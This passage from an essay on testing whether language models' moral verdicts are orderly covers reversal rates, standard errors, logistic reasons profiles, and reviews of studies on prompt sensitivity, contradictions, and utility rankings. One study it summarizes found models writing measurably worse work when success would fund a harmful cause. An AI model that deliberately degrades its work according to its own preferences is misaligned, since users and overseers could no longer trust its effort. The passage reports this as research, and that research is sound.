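(Model D approves 48 or 49 times out of 50 at every step.)

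Model A's approval rate tracks the severity of the injury, while Model B's rises, drops sharply at the broken leg, and then rises again. But their average approval rates are 0.56 and 0.52, so a benchmark that reported only averages would make the two models look almost the same.

To decide whether a drop is real, the tester needs to know how far a measured share is likely to stray from the model's true rate. That is its standard error:

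SE(p̂) = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Here p̂ is the measured verdict probability and n is the number of samples. With 50 samples, the standard error is about 0.07 when p̂ is 0.5 and about 0.04 when it is 0.9. The formula fails at the extremes. It gives a standard error of zero for 50 approvals out of 50, even though a model with a true approval rate of 0.95 would produce such a run about one time in thirteen.

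For two neighboring steps, where the injury is worse at step j + 1 than at step j, the test for a reversal is

z = (p̂ⱼ − p̂ⱼ₊₁) / √( SEⱼ² + SEⱼ₊₁² )

Miller gives this formula for comparing the scores of two models, but it also works for comparing one model's answers to two scenarios. If the true rates are equal, z will exceed 1.645 by chance only about one time in twenty. Model B's drop from 0.88 to 0.20 has a standard error of 0.073, so z is about 9.3, and chance is not a plausible explanation. Model C's drop from 0.50 to 0.46, or from 25 approvals to 23, has a z of 0.4, which chance could easily produce.

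The formula applies when a stronger reason should raise approval. If the reason being strengthened counts against the act, as the friend's need for help does here, the tester swaps the two shares in the numerator. She has to decide whether approval should rise or fall before she sees the results.

The reversal rate summarizes many series:

R = (steps with a reversal) / (steps tested)

Model B's rate on this series is one in three, and the other models' rates are zero. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses a similar count in a study of steering models' moral preferences, but it includes every decrease between neighbors, however small. That would penalize Model D for chance variation, since its rates may fall by one answer in 50 and then rise again.

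A tester who runs many series needs a higher cutoff for z. A hundred series like Nadia's contain 300 steps, and if the model's true rates were flat throughout, a cutoff of 1.645 would produce about 15 false reversals. Raising the cutoff to about 3.6 makes even one false reversal in the whole set unlikely. But a drop in the middle of the range must then exceed about 0.36 to count with 50 samples a step, or about 0.11 with 500.

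Libert and colleagues measure order differently. They divide the net change from the first level to the last by the total movement along the way, with a correction for noise. Before the correction, Model A scores 0.94/0.94 = 1, and Model B scores 0.92/2.28, or about 0.40. Unlike R, their measure depends on the size of a reversal. But it scores steady movement the same in either direction, because they didn't want to prescribe which action is right. A model that approved less and less of Nadia's decision as the stranger's injury grew worse would score a perfect 1 and pass as coherent, but this would hardly show that the model recognized the injury as a reason to stay.

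### What a flat series can mean

Model D has no reversals, but it also shows no sensitivity to the injury. The difference between the last step and the first is 0.94 for Model A, 0.92 for Model B, 0.88 for Model C and close to zero for Model D. A reversal rate should always be reported with this difference, because a program that printed "permissible" in reply to everything would also have a reversal rate of zero.

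A flat series can have reasonable explanations. Model D's verdicts may reflect the view that any hurt stranger matters more than a sofa. The tester can check this by adding a case where the stranger is unhurt and just wants to chat, or by making the promise more important. If approval falls when the stranger is unhurt, the injury affected the earlier verdicts.

Model D may also just tend to say yes. To check, the tester asks the opposite question, whether it was *wrong* of Nadia to break the promise. Huang separates the two possibilities with a pair of sums. Let p₊ be the share of verdicts in Nadia's favor when "yes" means approval, and p₋ the share in her favor when "yes" means disapproval. Then

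stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
pull of the answer = p₊ − p₋

If Model D answers "yes" 97 percent of the time to both questions, p₊ is 0.97 and p₋ is 0.03. The stance is 0 and the pull is 0.94, so the apparent approval came entirely from a tendency to answer "yes". If Model D approves of Nadia 97 percent of the time whichever way the question is worded, the stance is 0.94 and the pull is 0.

Reversing a yes-or-no question isn't quite enough, because the word "yes", the first place on the printed list and the favorable verdict often coincide. Huang's fuller design replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, then independently varies the direction of the question, the meaning of the labels and the order of the answers. This can reveal a preference for the affirmative verdict itself, which reversal alone cannot. Huang found that preference in several recent models that looked almost unbiased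 on the simpler check.

Some answers contain no verdict because the model refuses or lists considerations on both sides. Dropping these answers without reporting them can itself create a pattern in the results. If a model refuses most often when the stranger is bleeding, the few answers left at that step may be unrepresentative. The tester should count "no verdict" as a third outcome and report how often it occurs at each step.

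### How many samples, and of what

Researchers can sometimes avoid repeated sampling by reading the probability of the first answer token directly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* The probabilities have no sampling noise, but not every company reveals them, and the method works only if the model answers before it writes any reasoning. Otherwise, the tester has to sample.

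The number of samples needed depends on the purpose. In Miller's example, the aim is to estimate an average score over many questions. Taking four samples per question instead of one halves the variance of the average, and even unlimited samples would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A reversal test compares two particular scenarios, so it needs far more samples of each.

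Fifty answers about Nadia can establish that Model B is erratic about Nadia, but they are weak evidence of how it handles promises in general, because they all concern one story. Miller shows that standard errors allowing for related questions can be more than three times as large as those treating every answer as independent. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analyzing evaluations, gives the same warning about repeated samples of one item. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based the uncertainty of the main comparisons on at most 18 dilemmas. For the reversal rate, the simplest safe procedure is to compute R for each series and treat each series as one observation. With m series, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of those rates divided by √m.

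Averaging too early can also make a disorderly model look orderly. Suppose Model B gives 0.04, 0.88, 0.20 and 0.96 in one wording of Nadia's story, and 0.04, 0.20, 0.88 and 0.96 in another. The averages are 0.04, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.96, with no reversal. Wasson and colleagues found a similar artifact in real data, where averaging made four of the five models appear to share a stable ranking of moral values. Libert and colleagues average over their five paraphrases before computing their measure of order, so that measure could miss Model B's reversal. Their separate measure of stability would still show that the two wordings disagree. It is better to look for reversals within each wording before averaging.

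Wasson and colleagues tested for a different kind of order, which doesn't need a graded series. They showed models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. If a model judges breaking a promise worse than lying, lying worse than stealing, and stealing worse than breaking a promise, its answers don't fit any ranking of the three. This test of transitivity is useful when the reasons being compared have no common unit. But it is easy to pass with few options, since random answers about three options avoid a circle three times out of four. Wasson and colleagues used seven kinds of violation, which make 21 pairs and over two million possible sets of answers, only 5,040 of which fit a ranking.

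### Building the reasons profile

The factorial scenarios supply the weights for the profile. Suppose they vary four things about Nadia's case: whether the injury is serious (x₁), whether someone else is already helping (x₂), whether her friend will lose a job if she doesn't turn up (x₃), and whether the stranger's jacket is red (x₄). Each x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the probability that the model approves. A logistic model gives each consideration one weight:

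log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

As an invented example, the weights could be −1 for the constant, +3 for a serious injury, −1.5 for another helper, −2 for the friend's job and 0 for the color of the jacket. With none of the considerations present, the model approves with probability 0.27. A serious injury raises this to 0.88. If someone else is also already helping, it falls to 0.62, and if the friend's job is at stake as well, it falls to 0.18. The weights have the signs most people would expect, and the color of the jacket makes no difference.

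The number of percentage points a weight adds depends on the other factors in the case. A serious injury adds 61 points when there is no other helper and the job is not at risk, but only 17 when there is another helper and the job is at risk, because approval then starts near zero. The average marginal component effect of a serious injury is its average effect over the four combinations of helper and job, about 45 points. This average is easier to explain than a weight of +3, but it depends on which cases the tester chose to average over.

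The profile should list every consideration with its weight and standard error, along with the reversal rate and the first-to-last difference for each graded series. This separates the two ways in which Coates and Swenson think agents differ, since the list of nonzero weights shows the range of reasons a model responds to, and the series show how consistently it handles them. To compare two profiles, such as those of one model with reasoning on and off, a tester can borrow Weller and Barkett's measure:

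cos θ = (β · β′) / ( |β| |β′| )

Here β and β′ are the two lists of weights. The result is 1 if the lists have the same relative weights, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

### Predicting verdicts on new scenarios

A set of weights can fit the scenarios it came from and be useless for others. The tester therefore keeps some scenarios back, uses the profile to predict the model's verdicts on them, and compares the predictions with the actual verdicts. She has to keep back whole stories, because correctly predicting the verdict on the second wording of Nadia's case shows very little if the first wording was used to build the profile. A better test is a story about a man who misses his daughter's school play to help a lost child, where the same kinds of reasons apply but almost all the details differ.

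A common measure of error is the log loss. If the model's verdict probability on new scenario i is pᵢ, the profile's prediction is qᵢ, and there are N new scenarios, then

L = −(1/N) Σ [ pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) ]

A lower number is better, but the number means little until the tester compares the profile with something simpler.

One rival is a constant answerer, which makes the same prediction for every scenario and can still do well. In Weller and Barkett's second study, five models classified consumer credit applicants as good or bad risks, and DeepSeek-v3.2 called only 5.5 percent of them good. A constant answerer that always predicted "bad" would have matched 94.5 percent of that model's decisions without knowing anything about the applicants.

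Weller and Barkett measured how often a weighted sum of the cues ranked an applicant the model had called good above one it had called bad, using cases left out of the fitting. A predictor that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5 on this measure. The weighted sums scored between 0.91 and 0.94 for the five models, which suggests that a few weights can capture a model's decisions well, at least when the cases are neat lists of facts rather than messier moral stories.

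The other rival, a keyword matcher, uses the same kind of logistic model but takes the words in the scenario as inputs instead of the considerations. "Bleeding" might raise the predicted approval of Nadia's choice and "promised" might lower it, regardless of who is bleeding or what was promised. If the keyword matcher predicts the language model's verdicts as well as the reasons profile does, the tester has no evidence that the language model responds to anything beyond those words.

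The two will predict the same verdicts unless the new scenarios are designed to distinguish them. In one scenario, the stranger is unhurt, but his bicycle has a broken wheel and he talks about a film full of blood. In another, he is badly hurt, but the description uses no alarming words. He can't put his weight on his foot, and it points the wrong way. If a profile still predicts the verdicts in these cases, that would rule out a crude dependence on vocabulary, though the model might still rely on subtler shortcuts in the text.

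### When a reason changes direction

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons raises a difficulty for the whole procedure. Dancy holds that a consideration that counts for an act in one situation can count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, a person's pleasure in an activity is usually a reason to let him continue, but a torturer's pleasure isn't. If Dancy is right, a model that gives the same consideration different weight in different situations may be judging well, and a tester who treated every switch between for and against as a fault would be penalizing good judgment.

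Graded series avoid much of the problem, because holism concerns what happens to a reason when *other* features of the situation change. In Nadia's series, the promise, the empty street and the dead phone stay the same while the injury gets worse. A holist can agree that in this setting a broken leg is a stronger reason to stay than a sprained ankle, without accepting that injuries always count in favor of staying.

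Changing the strength of a reason can change something else too. Perhaps a bystander with no training can do a lot for someone with a sprained ankle, such as giving him an arm to lean on, but very little for someone with a broken leg. Then Model B's drop at the third step might reflect a sensible doubt about whether Nadia was of any use. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer would ask about this, much as she would ask why a concert ticket for $6 million was a better buy than one for $5 million. The tester can rewrite the third step so that Nadia keeps the man warm and flags down a passing car. If approval rises above 0.88, the original series was flawed. If it stays near 0.20, doubt about Nadia's usefulness doesn't explain the drop, and the tester can try the next explanation.

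In factorial scenarios, a change of direction appears as an interaction, meaning that the effect of one consideration depends on another. Suppose a second passer-by is present. If the stranger has a bad cut, the second passer-by makes Nadia less necessary, and a model's approval of the broken promise falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If the stranger is pinned under a fallen beam that takes two people to lift, Nadia could do little alone, and the second passer-by raises approval from 0.40 to 0.80. The passer-by's average effect is zero, although her presence matters in both cases. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* makes the general point that an average effect near zero does not show that the factor has little influence.

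The logistic model can represent this if it has a weight for the combination, as the model in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) does for pairs of factors. With x₁ for the second passer-by and x₂ for the beam,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = 1.39 − 1.79x₁ − 1.79x₂ + 3.58x₁x₂

reproduces all four probabilities. Without the last term, the best-fitting weight for the passer-by would be zero, and the profile would wrongly record that the model ignores her.

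A holist might reply that no list of considerations is complete, so something unmentioned could always justify a reversal. That could explain any single reversal, but it is less convincing as an explanation of many, especially if they disappear or move when the tester changes only the wording.

The tester should also limit the interactions she includes. With five yes-or-no considerations there are 32 possible scenarios, and a logistic model with every possible interaction has 32 weights, so it can match any set of 32 verdict probabilities. She should therefore state which interactions she expects before she collects the answers, and check any others on new scenarios. Accurate prediction doesn't show that an interaction makes sense. It is easy to see why a heavy beam needs two people, but the logistic model would fit equally well if a language model reliably approved of helping the badly injured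 only when their jackets were red.

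## What has been found about the order in models' verdicts

Models A to D are fictional, but researchers have looked for the same strengths and faults in real models. Some rewrote a story to see whether the verdict stayed the same. Others checked a model's answers for contradictions, measured how much particular facts affected its verdicts, or had it pick one outcome from each of many pairs. These methods test different parts of Fischer and Ravizza's requirement. The studies also cover different generations of models, and a result from early 2025 may not hold for a later model.

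### Rewriting the story

A model's verdicts can hardly be orderly if they depend on how each story is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested for this dependence with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models, none newer than spring 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B), had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

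The models also judged eleven altered versions of each post, which produced about 129,000 more verdicts. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the one the model had given most often in three runs on the original post. In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed how they asked for the verdict. The last three rows of the table give its results for 100 unaltered posts.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
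|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A short persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5 percent for irrelevant details as noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3 percent of the original posts. But the two figures measure different things. The 8.3 percent is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip compares one new run with the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a new run departs from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Ordinary inconsistency would then explain a flip rate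 of roughly 3 to 6 percent, so irrelevant details probably do have a small effect. Still, more than nine verdicts in ten survived them.

The retellings had a much larger effect, mostly by moving verdicts from blaming one person to blaming everyone or no one. The events are the same in each retelling, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of narrator can subtly alter how deliberate someone's behavior seems, so the changed verdicts may not all be faults. They also adapted the instructions to each format, so the retelling may not account for all of the changes.

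Some of the persuasive remarks gave the models a real reason to change their verdicts. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and a sensible judge might blame him more after reading it. Other cases are harder to assess. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. His behavior toward his girlfriend was the same, but he now sounded less willing to consider her side. An interviewer could see that as a reason to think less of him, though it is a weaker reason to think he had wronged her.

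None of the rewrites makes a reason stronger by degrees, so the study can't detect a reversal. It does test a precondition for order, and it suggests that verdicts flip more often where a model is uncertain. The researchers ran each model 15 times on each of 200 posts and measured how widely its verdicts were spread. They estimate that an alteration would flip the verdict 15 to 25 percent of the time where a model was almost unanimous, and 35 to 55 percent of the time where it was about as uncertain as a 65–35 split between two verdicts. The strength of the link between uncertainty and flipping is unclear, because the paper gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 in its abstract but 0.23 to 0.49 in its main text.

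As the stranger's injury gets worse, even a sensible model may well reach a close case where it is uncertain about Nadia's broken promise. Rewording is most likely to change the verdict there, so the tester should use more wordings for that case than for those at the ends of the series.

Changing how the researchers asked for a verdict often affected the answer more than changing the story did. Moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With no instructions, the models often offered sympathy and practical advice, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. In this condition 55 percent of verdicts flipped. That figure is less reliable than the others because another model had to sort the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of it agreed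 only 66 percent of the time.

If a new system prompt creates a new mechanism, these flips would not count as disorder within a single mechanism. But then verdicts collected in one way would be poor evidence about verdicts collected in another.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent when the researchers varied how they asked. In the three models whose reasoning was visible, the researchers looked for passages that rechecked the conclusion or considered an alternative. When a model did either under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed only 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it did neither under any of them. The likely explanation is that hard cases prompt more checking, since different models tended to recheck the same stories.

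### Contradictory answers

A model could give stable verdicts and still explain them inconsistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions between whole answers. Their study is therefore closer to the imagined interview and to the requirement that another person could understand the pattern.

They wrote four stories. In one, a woman with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a choice between two hospital programs, and a remorseful employee who must be fired under company policy. Each prompt gave a story, then a remark in the spirit of one moral theory, then the question "Is this morally correct?" The theories were deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their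 outcomes; and virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. Each theory had three remarks per story, which makes 36 prompts.

Three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered them. The researchers used Gemini-based software and human annotators to translate the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what must be true, what may be true and what someone ought to do. For example, one answer described lying to the mother as possibly compassionate but worrying because it deceives a vulnerable person. This was translated as: *if* the child lies, the act is *possibly* compassionate and *necessarily* raises that concern. Each model gave three answers for each combination of story and theory, and the researchers counted how many of the three pairs of answers conflicted.

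The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. That figure comes from the case of the mother with dementia, where seven of nine pairs conflicted when the remarks concerned duties. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent, and Llama produced ten of those 19.

Even this lower rate is hard to trust, because some of the conflicts come from the translation. In one of Llama's answers about the mother, the rightness of the choice depended on its motivations and consequences. In another, it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, with the long-term effects in mind. A person could say both in the same conversation, but the researchers translated one as a description and the other as an obligation, and concluded that the two did not fully align. All three of Llama's pairs on this story count toward the 78 percent.

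The library example has a similar problem. Llama's output described sending money to small rural branches as "morally justifiable" in one answer and favoring the busy branches as potentially justifiable in another. The translation turned the first statement into an obligation, which produced a contradiction. If the answers meant only that each choice was permissible, they don't contradict each other.

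The three questions also probably don't always concern the same case. According to one remark about the library, rural residents had no alternative and would benefit enormously. According to another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total use of the library. These remarks describe different outcomes, so someone who judges by outcomes ought to answer them differently. In the story about the mother, one question is whether it is right to lie to her and another is about telling her the truth, so "yes" to the first and "no" to the second could express a single view.

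Two differently framed questions should count as the same case only if they ask about the same act and neither adds a relevant fact. Some of the remarks about the mother, such as the claim that blunt honesty "weaponizes" the truth against her, add no facts. If a remark like that changed a model's view of the same act, an interviewer would have good reason to object. But the researchers would have had to repeat identical questions to isolate the effect. They report one answer from each model to each prompt, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the conflicts.

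The study therefore gives only weak evidence that these three models lack an understandable pattern. It says nothing about much larger ones.

### Facts that change a judgment

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, measured how much particular facts mattered. They tested twelve models, most of them from late 2025 or 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the resulting 19 configurations with human data from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

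In the first experiment, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, so the doctors give the kidney to Patient A. In some versions, B has given up the habit after the diagnosis. The models rated B's responsibility for three things on a five-point scale. The table shows how much lower the average rating was when B had stopped.

| B's responsibility for | Models | People |
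|---|---|---|
| The habit | 0.11 lower | 0.08 lower |
| The organ failure | 0.46 lower | 0.33 lower |
| Not getting the kidney | 0.89 lower | 0.79 lower |

This is a small piece of a reasons profile, and most of it is easy to understand. Giving up smoking does not undo years of smoking, but it seems relevant to whether someone deserves to lose a transplant. The result for the organ failure is more puzzling, because B was already ill when he stopped, so stopping can't have made him less responsible for causing the illness. People's ratings show the same oddity, so a model can resemble people even if its pattern doesn't completely make sense.

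Whether B stopped or continued is a contrast with only two levels, like young and old in the Moral Machine. A second experiment came closer to a graded series by giving B a progressively better excuse:

1. B knew that the habit could damage his kidneys.
2. B didn't know, but could easily have found out.
3. B didn't know and had no easy way to find out.

The models' ratings of B's responsibility and fault changed little between the first two levels, then fell sharply at the third. People's ratings hardly changed. The models also treated a misinformed patient much like one who had no access to the facts, whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent. On average, then, a better excuse never led to noticeably harsher ratings. But an average over 19 configurations could hide reversals in some of them, and three levels allow only two steps in which a reversal could appear.

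In the second experiment, people and models were also asked who should get the kidney. Among the people, 67.6 percent chose Patient A, who had no harmful habit. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6 percent of trials. They also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models were consistent in holding B responsible but ignoring his responsibility when choosing. They read the reasoning in cases where a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. In most of them, the model acknowledged his responsibility, then set it aside in favor of equal treatment. An interviewer could follow this reasoning, since someone can blame a smoker for his illness and still think that doctors shouldn't ration care by blame.

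The preference remained when the researchers asked about the kidney without asking about responsibility, and when they replaced "decide randomly" with other phrases such as "flip a coin". However, it may depend on the details of the story. Dickerson and colleagues reported in 2025 that models rarely flip a coin in a similar dilemma. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients in their own story, who have the same prospects and differ only in the habit.

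Two models behaved differently from the rest. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time. GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to Patient B in roughly 20 percent of trials, while only 3.2 percent of people did. This is the hardest result in the study to understand, because nothing in the story favors B. The model may have been picking arbitrarily between patients it treated as equals, but it could have chosen the random option instead.

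The researchers also tried the story with lung cancer treatment and hip replacement. Smoking doesn't cause the arthritis that leads to hip replacement, but it makes wounds heal badly. The models accordingly held smokers much less responsible for their arthritis than for lung cancer or kidney failure. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a random draw in every kidney and lung trial, but gave the hip replacement to Patient A in 85 percent of trials. That shift makes sense if smoking affects how well the surgery will go, and Dancy's holism allows a reason's weight to change in this way. But most models still preferred a random draw, and the difference between the medical settings was not significant across models.

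Of the studies considered here, this one gives the best evidence on whether models recognize *moral* reasons. The models' judgments changed with morally relevant facts, usually in a direction that a person could explain. But the stories stated those facts plainly, so the models didn't have to find them.

### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the boldest claim about order. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped which outcome came first, to estimate the probability that a model would choose each outcome in a pair.

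They used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. The model should nearly always choose an outcome whose utility is much higher than the alternative's, and its choices should be split when the two utilities are close. The estimated utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for random answers.

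This is real evidence of order, but the test was fairly easy. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often differ greatly in value, and a model can easily rank outcomes such as a parrot, a war and a cure for a disease. A harder test would use outcomes of nearly equal value. Most of the questions were also about preference rather than right and wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues then varied amounts, such as the number of lives saved in different countries. For N units of a good X, they fitted the curve

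U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a measures how strongly the model responds to the number and b how much it values the good to begin with. Comparing the curves gives an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same value as one Japanese life. A model with these preferences could be perfectly orderly, since more lives always count for more. But its pattern would still be strange, because nationality would be working much like Edward's Yankees cap.

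An exchange rate of ten to one does not by itself show how strongly a model favors one nationality. If the curves for two countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. A rate of ten to one can therefore result from a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b when a = 1, or a gap of only 0.23 when a = 0.1. The model might have a strong bias, or it might have only a slight bias and barely respond to the number of lives. These would be different failures, so a tester should report a and b separately.

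The strongest criticism concerns the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when models are allowed to say they are indifferent. This matters for moral questions, where "neither" is often the best answer. If someone who values all lives equally must pick one of two letters, any small habit in how she picks will look like a preference. Mazeika and colleagues show each pair in both orders, which cancels out a habit of choosing whichever option comes first, but not other arbitrary habits, such as favoring a more familiar country name.

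Khan and colleagues also found that models' answers to opinion surveys depended on the format. They gave 180 questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. This is a reason not to treat survey answers as stable values, although the models tested are now old.

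Newer models show the same orderly rankings when they have to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or species. On average, the estimated utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The study extends the original result to newer models, but it doesn't answer the objection about indifference because the models again had to choose between two outcomes.

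Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferences affected the quality of the models' work. They asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of language models compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece was written for. Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to try hard, its work won 76.8 percent of the time, which shows that the models could do better work and that the panel could recognize it.

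In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this concerns reactivity. A model could judge one outcome better than another without the judgment affecting how well it writes. The result also does not prove that the rankings are empty, because a conscientious translator would work equally carefully whichever charity stood to benefit. There was one sign of a reaction when success would fund something harmful. The models then wrote worse than when the prompt named no cause, winning only 40.5 percent of comparisons. This might be the one case that weak reactivity requires. But the researchers chose causes that models had probably learned to avoid in training, so the drop could also be a trained response to certain topics.

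### Amounts as well as rankings

A model can rank things without cycles and still be inconsistent about how far apart they are. Suppose it estimates that a man would pay $40 for a lamp and $70 for a chair. It should then estimate that he would pay $30 to exchange the lamp for the chair. If it estimates $10 instead, it still ranks the chair above the lamp, but its three estimates are inconsistent.

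Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mismatch in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' judgments. The models were judging what another person would pay, not giving moral verdicts, but the test corresponds to part of the demand for order. A ranking alone wouldn't show whether a model gives similar weight to $1,000 in cash for Matilda and $1,000 off her rent.

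Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to Matilda's example when they studied how models value future money. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. At any given delay, a larger payment should be at least as attractive as a smaller one. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each model's choices and excluded models without consistent curves from the main analysis. This is reasonable for a study of patience, but the excluded models would be the most interesting ones in a study of order.

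A smooth curve can also hide a reversal in a model that the researchers kept. A curve fitted to Model B's approval rates of 0.04, 0.88, 0.20 and 0.96 would still rise, because the last two rates are higher on average than the first two. The curve for lives saved has the same weakness. Researchers could find out whether any real model resembles the erratic Matilda by checking each step for a reversal in the choices they have already collected, starting with the models they left out.

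## Whether the recognized reasons are grounded in reality

A model's verdicts could be orderly and still badly wrong about the world. Suppose a model has picked up the false claim that tap water is poisonous to anyone over seventy. It judges that a waiter does wrong if he serves a glass of tap water to a woman of 75, and that serving her a jug is worse. The model excuses him if she told him she was 69. An interviewer who knew about the false belief could make sense of these verdicts, even though the water would not poison her.

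Another model makes no factual errors, but its approval depends on a stranger's name. It approves of Nadia breaking a promise in order to stay with an injured stranger named Oliver if he has at least a sprained ankle. If the stranger is named Omar, it approves only when he is bleeding heavily. Approval rises with the severity of the injury in both series, so neither contains a reversal. But the model doesn't approve of her staying with Omar when he has a broken leg, and his name is not a reason to leave him on the road.

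Fischer and Ravizza's phrase "minimally grounded in reality" could exclude either model. On a factual reading, the agent must get the facts of the situation roughly right. On a normative reading, what the agent treats as reasons must really be reasons. The two failures are easy to confuse because a false belief can make an irrelevant feature seem to matter, as it did when Edwina believed that only people in Yankees caps feel pain. If a model's verdicts depend on the stranger's name, the tester should find out what the model infers from the name. It may infer that Omar has relatives nearby who will come for him. The tester can add to both versions that the man lives alone and knows nobody in town. If the difference in verdicts disappears, the model was probably guessing at a fact. If the difference remains, that guess does not explain it.

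### Relevant and irrelevant differences

To check the factual reading, the tester can ask about the facts in a separate conversation, then add a correction to the story and ask for the verdict again. If the model stops blaming the waiter once told that the water is harmless, it had a false belief but responded sensibly to harm. The tester should also ask the model to retell the story. If its verdict depends on a detail missing from the story, it has invented a fact.

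The normative reading calls for pairs of stories with exactly one difference, which is relevant in some pairs and irrelevant in others. She needs both kinds. A model that gave the same verdict on everything would do perfectly on the irrelevant pairs, and one that changed its verdict at every edit would look sensitive on the relevant ones. A simple summary is

D = (average |Δp| over relevant pairs) − (average |Δp| over irrelevant pairs),

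where Δp is the difference in verdict probability between the two stories in a pair. If a worse injury moves the verdict by 0.60 on average and a change of name moves it by 0.35, D is only 0.25. Small values of Δp mean little, because two stories with the same true rate of 0.5 will differ by about 0.08 on average through chance alone when the tester takes 50 samples of each. D also ignores direction, so she has to check separately that a worse injury raises approval.

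*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers 22 models and three features that it treats as morally relevant: the consequences of an act, how emotionally striking the case is, and how close the people in it are to each other. Nearly all the models changed their judgments significantly with the context. But a model that agreed with people about the basic version of a case did not necessarily shift as people did when the context changed. Agreement on single verdicts is therefore poor evidence that a model responds to the same features as people do.

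Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant differences affect models' moral judgments by adding a short emotional passage before a moral question in the prompt. The passage could be pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. The idea came from psychology experiments in which people seemed to become more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower.

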